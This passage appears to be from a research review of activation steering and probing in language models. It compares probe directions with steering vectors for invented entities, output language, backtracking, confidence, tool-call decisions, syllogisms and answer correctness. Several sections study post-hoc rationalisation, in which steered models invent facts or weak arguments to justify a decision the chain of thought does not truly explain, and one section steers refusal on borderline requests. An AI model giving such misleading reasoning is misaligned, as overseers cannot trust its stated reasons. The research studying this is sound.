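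In Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues used dual steering and ordinary addition to turn verbs into their third-person form. Dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains", while ordinary addition temporarily moved much of it to unrelated words such as "to". They also prove that dual steering minimises changes to other concepts if the output probabilities separate cleanly into the concept and everything else, and if the probe gives the concept's true probability for every state. The second assumption is hard for a trained probe to meet. If the probe also puts weight on directions that don't affect the output, moving along those directions reaches the desired score with the least change to the output, so dual steering would change the score but have little effect on the output.

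A single probe can combine directions that affect the model's output with directions that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give false answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

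Removing features that ranked high in both probe weight and influence on the answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. This is unsurprising, because they had selected those features for that influence. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, even though it changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did. Removing random features flipped 1%. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct, so they did not make the model more honest.

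### Perfect detection of invented entities, but limited control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a direction that can be read but does not steer the model as intended. When asked questions about fictional entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", Gemma 2-2B made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real entities with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the two sets' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Galeone and colleagues suspect that this vector captured differences in how the prompts were built.

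Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction without using any hidden states. They used the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, which has one row per token. Adding a token's row to the state raises that token's score. They averaged the rows of four words that typically open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for four compliant words, such as "The" and "Yes". They built a second detection direction the same way, from cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". This detection direction separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine between the difference in means and the refusal direction was −0.06.

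The 83-degree angle between the two directions depends on hand-picked words. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", which makes the angle smaller, but they treat "It" in opposite ways. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, but they used the same word lists each time, so other words might give a different angle. The failure of the difference in means is stronger evidence because it concerns what the model wrote. The hand-picked detection direction did give some control over the output. Steering with it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on the 50 real questions.

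One likely obstacle is the model's tendency to copy the name in the question. At the end of the Norlandia prompt, it gives about 99% probability to the fragment "Nor". That leaves at most 1% for refusal words, so the responsiveness of refusal at that position is no more than 0.1, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with output format, which a single direction can both detect and control. Gemma 2-2B always wraps JSON in code-block markers unless the prompt forbids it. They subtracted the output row of the code-block marker from that of the opening brace. The resulting direction separates the hidden states of the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from all 32 test queries while keeping every answer correct. None of 100 random directions did this. However, the difference in means between the two formats, which is also a reasonable way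 to construct a direction, was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

Galeone and colleagues reject the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling direction as a test of steerability. When they compared a difference in means with the direction that controls the behaviour, the cosine was close to chance for both format and invented entities, although only format was easy to steer. Many different directions can also detect the same thing. The two detectors of invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The two behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction could also detect. The format direction had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction, which controls the response to invented entities, had only about 0.7. This comparison requires a direction that already steers, so it cannot replace a steering experiment.

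When the detection direction was rotated by 15 degrees towards refusal, refusals on new questions rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But these tests did not compare the rotated vector with the original one. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced a refusal rate between 80% and 90%, so the rotation itself may have contributed little. Most of the experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, and the largest model, Gemma 2-9B, resisted the same intervention.

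Even steering in the right place may not change the output enough. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a model with only 25.7 million parameters that answers synthetic questions about cause and effect. Its answers tend to follow the correlation in the evidence, even when the true causal effect has the opposite sign and a probe can decode the causal structure from its hidden states. Replacing the states at the evidence tokens with those from a matching run without this bias produced 89% of the desired shift. Adding a vector in the same place lowered a measure of the bias only from 0.382 to 0.264, far from Xun's preset target of 0.08. The bias was still falling at the highest strength tested, so a stronger vector might have lowered it further. But steering had also made the answers less sensitive to the true causal effect, a serious side effect for a method meant to improve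 causal reasoning.

### Output language: a direction that does control

The language a model writes in is easy to decode from its hidden states and can also be steered. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using about 1.32 million generated texts. For each pair of languages and each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components of the hidden states of translated sentences and kept the one that best separated the two languages. This method finds an axis without training a probe or taking a difference in means.

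Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18, and 99.4% of the characters in the resulting text were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. The model gives Chinese tokens very little probability in an English context, so their responsiveness is low and a small push should have almost no effect. Srivastav's push towards Chinese was much larger, at five times the average distance between the two languages along the axis. Shafran and Geva's formula describes only the start of such a push, so it does not rule out success at high strength.

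Being able to control a model's output with a direction does not imply that the model depends on that direction. Removing a language axis from the hidden states in early and middle layers hardly changed how much Chinese the model wrote, but removing it at layer 24 reduced the share of Chinese to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the axis is one useful part of a broader representation of language.

The best layers for steering also differed between models, language pairs and directions, and probe accuracy may not help to find them. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of speech models. The rank correlation was 0.004 in one test on Whisper and 0.64 in one on HuBERT. In all eight combinations of model and language pair that Srivastav compared, steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than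 steering away from it. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

Srivastav's axis also did better than contrastive activation addition, which uses a difference in means. With pushes of matched size on Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese succeeded in 24.5% of cases with Srivastav's axis and 11.2% with contrastive activation addition. Steering towards English succeeded in 47.5% and 25.2%, respectively. Class means therefore do not always have the advantage. Principal components did badly in Im and Li's analysis, but that analysis used the directions of greatest variation, whereas Srivastav selected a component for how well it separated the classes.

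Stronger steering had worse side effects. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92.0% of 200 ARC-Easy science questions correctly. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions and lowered its accuracy to 80.5%, mainly because 13% of its responses contained no valid final answer. Of the valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although the model may have failed to give a valid answer more often on difficult questions. When the prompt asked for Chinese instead, accuracy was 85.5%, but the model reasoned in Chinese on only 70.5% of the questions. With strong steering, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

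In every model and direction that Srivastav tested across the full depth of the network, strong steering damaged the text when applied in late layers, typically from about three quarters of the way through. The text became repetitive or used a narrower range of tokens. Output from steering at these layers can therefore be almost entirely Chinese characters because the model is repeating itself.

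## Steering how a model reasons: backtracking, confidence and decisions

Steering can make a reasoning model backtrack more or less often, express more or less confidence, or make a different decision and argue for it. These changes are among the most reliable effects of steering, but they can occur without improving the answers. Researchers have also measured how steering changes the way a model reasons much more thoroughly than how it affects whether the answers are correct.

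### Vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing

Venhoff and colleagues tried to control the behaviours that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from probability to lateral thinking, and collected chains of thought from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller Qwen and Llama models trained to reason like R1). GPT-4o then split the chains into passages and gave each one of six labels: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation or backtracking. For example, it labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty estimation in a chain of thought about a riddle asking what has cities but no houses.

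Five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response on 100 of the tasks, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The distilled models also spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, uncertainty and example testing. Both groups spent similar shares on initialising and deduction, so Venhoff and colleagues left those two out of their steering tests.

The vector for a behaviour starts as the average of the hidden states over each labelled passage (up to ten tokens) and the token just before it, where the model predicts the passage's first word. The mean over the whole dataset is then subtracted, and the result is scaled to the length of an average hidden state.

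To choose a layer, they look for the one where adding the vector would most change the next token's probabilities. Testing every vector at every layer and passage would take a very large number of runs, so they estimate the effect with attribution patching:

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

Here u is the candidate vector and L measures the change in the next-token probabilities. The gradient ∂L/∂h gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of the hidden state, and a single backward pass computes it for all layers. Venhoff and colleagues average the size of this estimate over all passages and pick the layer with the highest average. They exclude early layers where the vectors closely resemble the embeddings of particular tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method selected layer 12 of 32 for every behaviour.

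Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 new tasks, using GPT-4o to label the behaviours, though they acknowledge that its labels are sometimes wrong. Adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed its behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. They give the sizes of these changes only in a chart and did not report whether the steered models answered correctly. Responses were capped at 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off some before the model reached an answer.

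One of their examples shows that such a change may matter little. They asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, the model recalled that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts, and correctly calculated that there are 22,100 possible hands. With the vector for adding knowledge, it also listed the four suits and explained why combinations are important, but the calculation didn't need this extra background.

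### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether a backtracking vector does more than raise the score of the word "Wait". They used the distilled Llama model and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek trained it. They ran the same chains of thought through both models and computed a difference in means from each model's hidden states at layer 10. They took these states from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, because the resulting vectors steered better than those from states during backtracking.

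The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model already had a direction that can trigger backtracking in the reasoning model, and training on reasoning seems to have changed how the later layers respond to it. In Shafran and Geva's formula, the two models would have similar vectors v but different Jacobians J.

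Ward and colleagues tested whether the base model's vector directly boosts "Wait" by multiplying the vector by the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores. The vector did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did raise these scores but steered less well. The layer-10 vector must therefore work mainly through what later layers compute from it.

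Ward and colleagues still measured success by the share of the output that was "wait" or "hmm". This measure agreed acceptably with human and GPT-4o judgments of backtracking, but they did not test whether the additional backtracking corrected any errors. Random noise also raised the share of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent, although the backtracking vector had a much clearer effect. Some of the increase could therefore be a general response to disturbed hidden states.

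The direction also worked poorly as a probe. It was present throughout much of the reasoning, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. By contrast, Galeone and colleagues' detector of invented entities classified perfectly but gave limited control. Ward and colleagues suspect that their direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models, so other models may work differently.

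### Confidence and commitment

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what makes a model settle on an answer instead of reconsidering it. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. In each chain of thought, they located the answer proposals, sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of the chains, reconsidering never changed the model's answer, which it proposed about five to nine times.

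Cheng and colleagues built two vectors, each a difference in means. For the confidence direction, they followed each proposal with an unfinished sentence that prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the mean state for low ratings from the mean state for high ratings. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the mean state at earlier proposals from the mean state at final ones.

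They tested both directions on 500 held-out proposals, adding and subtracting each vector. The table below gives the difference between adding and subtracting on two measures: the probability that the next token is a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But", and the model's confidence rating.

| Model | Direction | Difference in backtracking probability | Difference in confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
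| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence and commitment directions changed the chance of backtracking by similar amounts, but only the confidence direction had a large effect on the rating. The gap was even wider when steering towards low confidence, where the maximum rating of 9 cannot limit the effect. In that case, the commitment direction changed the rating only 6% to 19% as much as the confidence direction did.

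The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122 in the layers around the best one for confidence steering. Such directions can still have similar effects because later layers can turn very different changes in activations into similar changes in token scores. The commitment direction seems to act almost directly on word choice. When Cheng and colleagues converted it into token scores, its negative side favoured words like "However" and "But", and in Olmo its positive side favoured the marker that ends the reasoning. Olmo's confidence direction instead separated words like "flawless" from words like "questionable". A plausible explanation for the one-way transfer is that the confidence direction changes an assessment that influences both the next word and the rating, while the commitment direction mostly changes the next word.

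Two controls support this explanation. Cheng and colleagues built another direction from proposals with a high or low probability of backtracking. It steered backtracking better than the other two directions, but changed the confidence rating by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. They also rebuilt the confidence direction from proposals at similar positions in the chain, to check that it did not only separate late proposals from early ones. The new version removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

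However, the models may not normally use this direction to decide when to stop. In the distilled model, steering along the confidence direction strongly changed the probability of backtracking, but a hidden state's position along it did not correlate with whether the proposal was final.

The confidence direction also changed the length of the reasoning. Steering towards confidence from a mid-chain proposal onwards removed 1,323 tokens and about four further proposals on average, while steering away from it added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases, partly because Cheng and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept it stable. In one competition problem, Olmo reached the correct answer, 107, both with and without steering. Without steering, it proposed 107 and then wondered whether the answer might be smaller. With steering towards confidence,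 it proposed 107 and stopped.

Suppressing doubt early was riskier. Weak steering from the start of the response shortened the reasoning by 8% to 20%, depending on the model, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct answers in 120 attempts. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the average accuracy loss but saved fewer tokens. Shortening reasoning this way therefore requires some means of preserving the useful checks.

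### Decisions that a probe can read before the reasoning

Steering can also change what a reasoning model decides to do. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool (an outside function such as a weather lookup) or responds without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which pair requests with lists of tools that may or may not be suitable.

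A linear probe predicted this decision from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. Probes trained on states about 5% of the way through the reasoning did worse, but by the end the AUROC was close to 1. The decision predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at its end more than 80% of the time.

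These scores do not prove that the model has already decided. The prompt lists the tools, so a probe could score well by detecting whether one of them suits the request, and the model could still use its reasoning to decide.

To test whether the signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the mean state before responses without a tool from the mean state before tool calls. They added this vector to encourage tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them. They tested each condition on 100 new examples in which the unsteered model had made the opposite decision. At the highest strength, steering reversed the following shares of decisions.

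| Model | Benchmark | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated vector, which separates true from false answers in a logic task, reversed no decisions, so the effect was not a response to just any large disturbance. However, these figures count all changed decisions, whether or not they were improvements. In one example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen correctly explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want to play the song and that the available function was for volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

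GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered response with the original and sorted the change into one of six categories. They chose the same category for 62 to 93 of the 100 pairs in each condition, whereas random choices would match for about 17. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, they agreed on the category in 161 cases where steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered response used invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it mentioned a problem, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismissed it with a weak argument.

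The reasoning looked different when steering suppressed a call, with invented support in only four of the 88 reversals on which the judges agreed. In 29, the reasoning contained much more hedging and re-evaluation than before, in 32 it went back and forth between the two decisions, and in 23 it argued fluently for the new one. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered reasoning raised doubts about whether the tool required a state as well as a city, and the response ended with a request for more information. The difference may arise because calling an unsuitable tool requires a false justification, while a reason for caution is nearly always available. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have influenced their choices.

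Steering usually lengthened the reasoning, including in many cases where the decision did not change. When Qwen kept its original tool call on When2Call despite suppression, its reasoning was 2.3 times as long as before. In one such case, the reasoning went back and forth at length over whether a weather tool could handle a Mexican state, and the model then made the same call.

### Is the chain of thought an explanation?

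Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a decision the model has already made. Their experiment does show that a fluent argument is weak evidence about what caused a decision. The steered model's reasoning appealed to the user's supposed wishes and never mentioned the vector, but without the vector the model would have decided differently.

The reasoning may still have played a part in the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector at every token of the prompt and the response, so it could have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the decision. One of their results supports this possibility. At the highest steering strength, Qwen reversed 18% to 29% of its decisions with its reasoning switched off, compared with 26% to 62% when it reasoned. Switching off the reasoning should have made little difference if it only justified a decision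 already made.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five ordinary instruction-tuned models on yes-or-no questions, using a difference-in-means vector from the last token before the reasoning. In some chains of thought, the models invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed from it, so the false premise could have led to the wrong answer. In others, they stated only true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, so the written steps cannot account for that answer.

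This vector also remained active while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted directly on the answer token. Random vectors of the same length changed many answers too, though always fewer than this vector did. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, they had little success in changing its answers.

How much the written steps matter also depends on the task. Cox and colleagues could predict a model's final answer before it began reasoning with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about anachronisms, a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model may thus have an answer before it reasons and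 still change it when the text supports another.

Written steps appear to play a larger role in longer calculations. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer immediately. It answered correctly 14% of the time after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain, so in most cases it could not have had the correct answer at the start.

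A question that invites a quick wrong answer gives the opposite result. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of the 204 responses that gave a clear answer. Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read which answer Qwen favoured before it gave one. In five of six responses that correctly ended with "drive", the reading was still "walk". Nine of the ten correct responses came from runs with extended reasoning, so reasoning may occasionally have overridden the answer Qwen initially favoured, though the sample is very small.

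A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have found the answer without it. For easier decisions, the text may only justify an answer the model had already chosen, and the quality of the text doesn't show whether this happened. Hidden states might help to show it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes probes that predict, before the model starts reasoning, whether it will rationalise an answer suggested by a hint in the prompt.

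### Steering towards logical form

Steering can also make a model's logical judgments more accurate, but the best example uses much more than a constant vector. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if all things with fins live in the desert and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. Language models often reject valid arguments like this one because the conclusion is implausible, and accept invalid arguments whose conclusions are true.

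Maraia and colleagues paired each syllogism with an abstract version that replaced the nouns with letters, as in "All A are B". They then trained small neural networks, called Abstractors, to predict the hidden state of a matching abstract syllogism from the hidden state of an ordinary one. Training moved each prediction closer to the state of an abstract syllogism with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity.

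Steering takes two passes. The model first reads the syllogism normally, and the Abstractors predict a target state â at each of five or six middle layers. The model then reads it again while the software replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αâ

where α rises gradually over the course of the syllogism. This is the same as adding α(â − h), so the steering vector is different for each input.

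Their main score is accuracy multiplied by (1 − gap), where the gap is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms in which logic and plausibility agree and those in which they conflict. With equal numbers of both, a model that is right on 95% of the syllogisms where they agree and 55% of those where they conflict has an accuracy of 75% but a score of 45%. Steering raised the average score of six models on English syllogisms from 58.1% to 97.0%. Part of this increase comes from the shrinking penalty for bias. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy rose by about 15 points while the score rose by more than 40.

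Maraia and colleagues compared steering with a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On the same test data, steering scored 95.0% and fine-tuning 98.6% on Qwen-2.5-7B, 98.3% and 98.8% on Gemma-2-9B, and 94.8% and 88.1% on Mistral-7B. Steering was competitive but not generally better. The models did much worse when asked to reason step by step, scoring 81.7%, 69.9% and 34.3% respectively, because the written steps often contained the same bias. One model judged an invalid argument about cows and birds to be valid, giving as one reason that birds are not mammals, which no premise had stated.

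Users can switch the steering off without changing the model's weights, which is its advantage over fine-tuning, but it still requires training. The Abstractors for Qwen-2.5-7B contain about 43 million weights in total, based on the layer sizes that Maraia and colleagues list, and their training uses the correct validity labels.

These labels also make it uncertain whether the steered model reasons more abstractly. An Abstractor could learn to recognise valid syllogisms and pass its answer to the model. A separate classifier trained on the same kind of hidden states judged the validity of English syllogisms with about 95% accuracy, so those states contain the information an Abstractor would need. Gemma-2-9B judged about 98% of the ordinary syllogisms correctly with steering, but only 84% of the abstract ones. If steering only made the model treat ordinary syllogisms like abstract ones, the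 model should not have done so much better on the ordinary ones. The dataset contains only 24 logical forms, and Maraia and colleagues do not mention keeping any of them out of training, so the Abstractors may have learned each form individually.

The answers became more accurate, and the improvement partly carried over to languages the Abstractors were not trained on. But the model answered only "valid" or "invalid" in these tests, so the results do not show whether steering would also improve a written chain of thought. Stronger steering lowered accuracy on general exam questions, more on factual subjects than on logic and algebra.

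## Steering towards correct answers: direct comparisons of the two directions

Steering towards backtracking or confidence changes how a model reasons and affects its accuracy only indirectly. A more direct approach is to label hidden states by whether the reasoning is on course or the answer is right, and build a vector from those labels. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering a habit such as backtracking can improve answers, a vector built for correctness should in theory improve them too. Most attempts use the same fixed vector for every question. Such vectors, whether built from probe weights or class means, have rarely made models more accurate, and the exceptions seem to work mainly by making the model write out its steps.

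### ChainSearch: three kinds of vector in a very small model

Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of the Countdown numbers game. The player combines some or all of six given numbers, using the four arithmetic operations, to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, but multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 solves the puzzle. The model writes down each step and the numbers that remain, and it can write "BACK" to return to an earlier state. After training on about 800,000 worked searches, it solved 71% of test puzzles, all with targets that did not appear in training.

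Each step of the game can be labelled exactly by whether the target is still reachable from the remaining numbers, and the final expression by whether it equals the target. Early in the reasoning, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Part of this rise is expected, because by then the written steps usually show whether the search has reached the target.

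Nwadike and colleagues compared three vectors of equal length: the probe's weights, the difference in means between correct and incorrect cases, and an optimised vector. To find the optimised vector, they froze the model and used gradient descent to maximise the probability of a correct final expression, given the steps the model had already written. The optimised vectors resembled the other two at only a few attention heads.

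They then ran the model on 256 new puzzles with and without steering, and counted the final answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. When they steered attention heads, no setting corrected more than five answers. The difference in means corrected five answers and made four correct ones wrong, while the optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe weights corrected three and made seven wrong.

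These counts are too small to rank the vectors. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as the probe's three to seven would occur about a third of the time. The counts rule out a large benefit, but a gain of one percentage point could go undetected because it would be only two or three of the 256 puzzles.

Nwadike and colleagues tested 236 conditions. They varied the step at which they steered, the part of the model and the number of heads, and also reversed the sign of the vector, but nothing helped consistently. Steering before every arithmetic step changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did change the length of the search and how often the model wrote "BACK". However, the comparison of steering strengths used only 16 puzzles per setting, so it could easily have missed a better strength.

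The failure of the optimised vector is the most informative of the three, because gradient descent could find a useful direction even if the probe and the class means both missed it. But the vector was trained only to make the right expression more likely after a fixed set of written steps, whereas in the test it also changed the steps themselves. The right next step depends on the puzzle, and a vector that is identical for every puzzle contains no information about which step to take. For example, multiplying 10 by 50 is a good start for a target of 425 but a bad one for many other targets.

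### Errors on medical questions that the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, compares the two directions on a full-size model and a more practical task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". Since more than 99% of all wrong answers exceeded 200 tokens, the label effectively means an occasional mistake on a question the model usually gets right, rather than unusually long reasoning. About 31% of the wrong answers received this label, and Liu classified most of the others as errors of medical fact or logic.

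A linear probe on the last hidden state of each response partly separated overthinking errors from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors. A second probe separated overthinking errors from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy. When Liu instead probed the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, overthinking was barely detectable, so the signal seems to develop while the model reasons.

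Liu then tried to correct errors on 1,273 new questions with 29 configurations of fixed linear steering. The configurations included differences in means, probe weights, vectors taken from the end of the question, steering at several layers at once, and combinations of up to five directions. The unsteered model answered about 65% of the questions correctly. No configuration significantly improved accuracy, and seven significantly reduced it.

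The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of direction at layer 16 and strength 1.5. Liu either added one general vector on every question, or estimated the likely type of error from the hidden state and added the vector for that type.

| Direction | One vector for every question | Vector for the estimated error type |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | −12.1 | −0.2 |
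| Probe weights | −3.0 | −1.2 |

The targeted vectors changed individual answers but had almost no net effect on accuracy. With the targeted difference in means, about 142 wrong answers became right and about 144 right answers became wrong. Some of these changes may be random, because Liu generated the answers with a little sampling noise. Other vectors aimed at one type of error changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, except that steering strongly along an overthinking probe's direction lowered it by 3.8 points. Steering along the same direction at half the strength raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was within the range of chance.

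The loss of 12.1 points came from adding a vector that was meant to point towards correct answers. For each of three types of error, Liu subtracted the mean state of the wrong responses from the mean state of correct ones. The three resulting vectors were similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.82, and the general vector was the part they shared. Adding it corrected about 125 wrong answers but made about 279 correct answers wrong. Liu also found that harmful steering shifted the answers towards one option, which then made up between a third and a half of all responses.

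It is unclear why the general vector did so much more harm than the targeted ones. Liu's figures imply a cosine similarity of about 0.94 between them, so their directions differed little. The targeted method had to estimate an error type before steering, so the two methods may have differed in how often they steered.

Other tests showed a similar pattern. Nine steering configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed medical accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions, the targeted vector left Llama's accuracy unchanged, while the general vector lowered it by 7 points.

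Faulty code could also produce null results, so Liu used the same code to steer refusal, which other researchers had already done successfully. The unsteered model refused four of 50 borderline requests. Steering against compliance raised this to nine at most, while steering towards compliance had no clear effect. In seven cases the model refused more when steered against compliance than when steered towards it, and the reverse never happened. The code therefore works, but the effect is modest for a behaviour that should be easy to steer.

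### What the null results can rule out

Each of Liu's tests had a statistical power of only about 20%, so it would have missed a small real improvement about four times in five. The best evidence concerns the targeted difference-in-means vector, whose effect has a 95% confidence interval of −2.8 to +2.4 points. A gain of five points is therefore very unlikely, but one or two points is possible.

Liu argues that the 29 tests are much stronger together, because if every configuration really gained at least 2.5 points, the chance of seeing all of them near zero would be below one in 10¹⁵. That calculation assumes the tests are independent and all have the same true effect, but they used the same questions and many related vectors, and one configuration could work slightly while the others failed. Unsteered accuracy also varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, a wider range than most of the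 measured effects, although Liu always compared steering with a baseline from the same run.

The harmful results are easier to detect, and Liu uses them to explain why steering failed. In one experiment, Liu deleted the overthinking direction instead of adding to it, by removing each hidden state's component along the difference between the class means at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 131 wrong answers becoming correct and 177 correct answers becoming wrong. (Liu's summary calls this method LEACE, but it is a simpler projection that does not use the LEACE formula.) The loss was specific to this direction. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 points at worst.

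This loss has two possible explanations. The overthinking signal may share its direction with other information the model needs to answer medical questions, so changing the signal also disturbs that information. Liu calls this entanglement. Alternatively, the direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning, so removing it takes away something the model uses both when it succeeds and when it fails. Liu accepts that the data fit both explanations equally well. Under either one, the direction is not a separate error signal that researchers can remove without side effects.

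Liu also proposes a measure that might predict when steering will fail. The measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies outside the direction common to the three error types. The overthinking vector scored 0.119 and the refusal vector 0.999, which Liu takes as a sign that refusal has a direction of its own. But the common direction is an average that includes the overthinking vector and excludes the refusal vector, so refusal was bound to score higher. When Liu included refusal in the average, overthinking scored 0.335 and refusal 0.851. Liu compared only one steerable and one unsteerable behaviour, so the measure's ability to predict failure remains a hypothesis.

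### An adapter, a gate and a score

A small neural network did slightly better than any fixed vector. Liu trained an adapter that reads the hidden state h and adds a correction f(h), so the push differs from state to state:

h′ = h + f(h)

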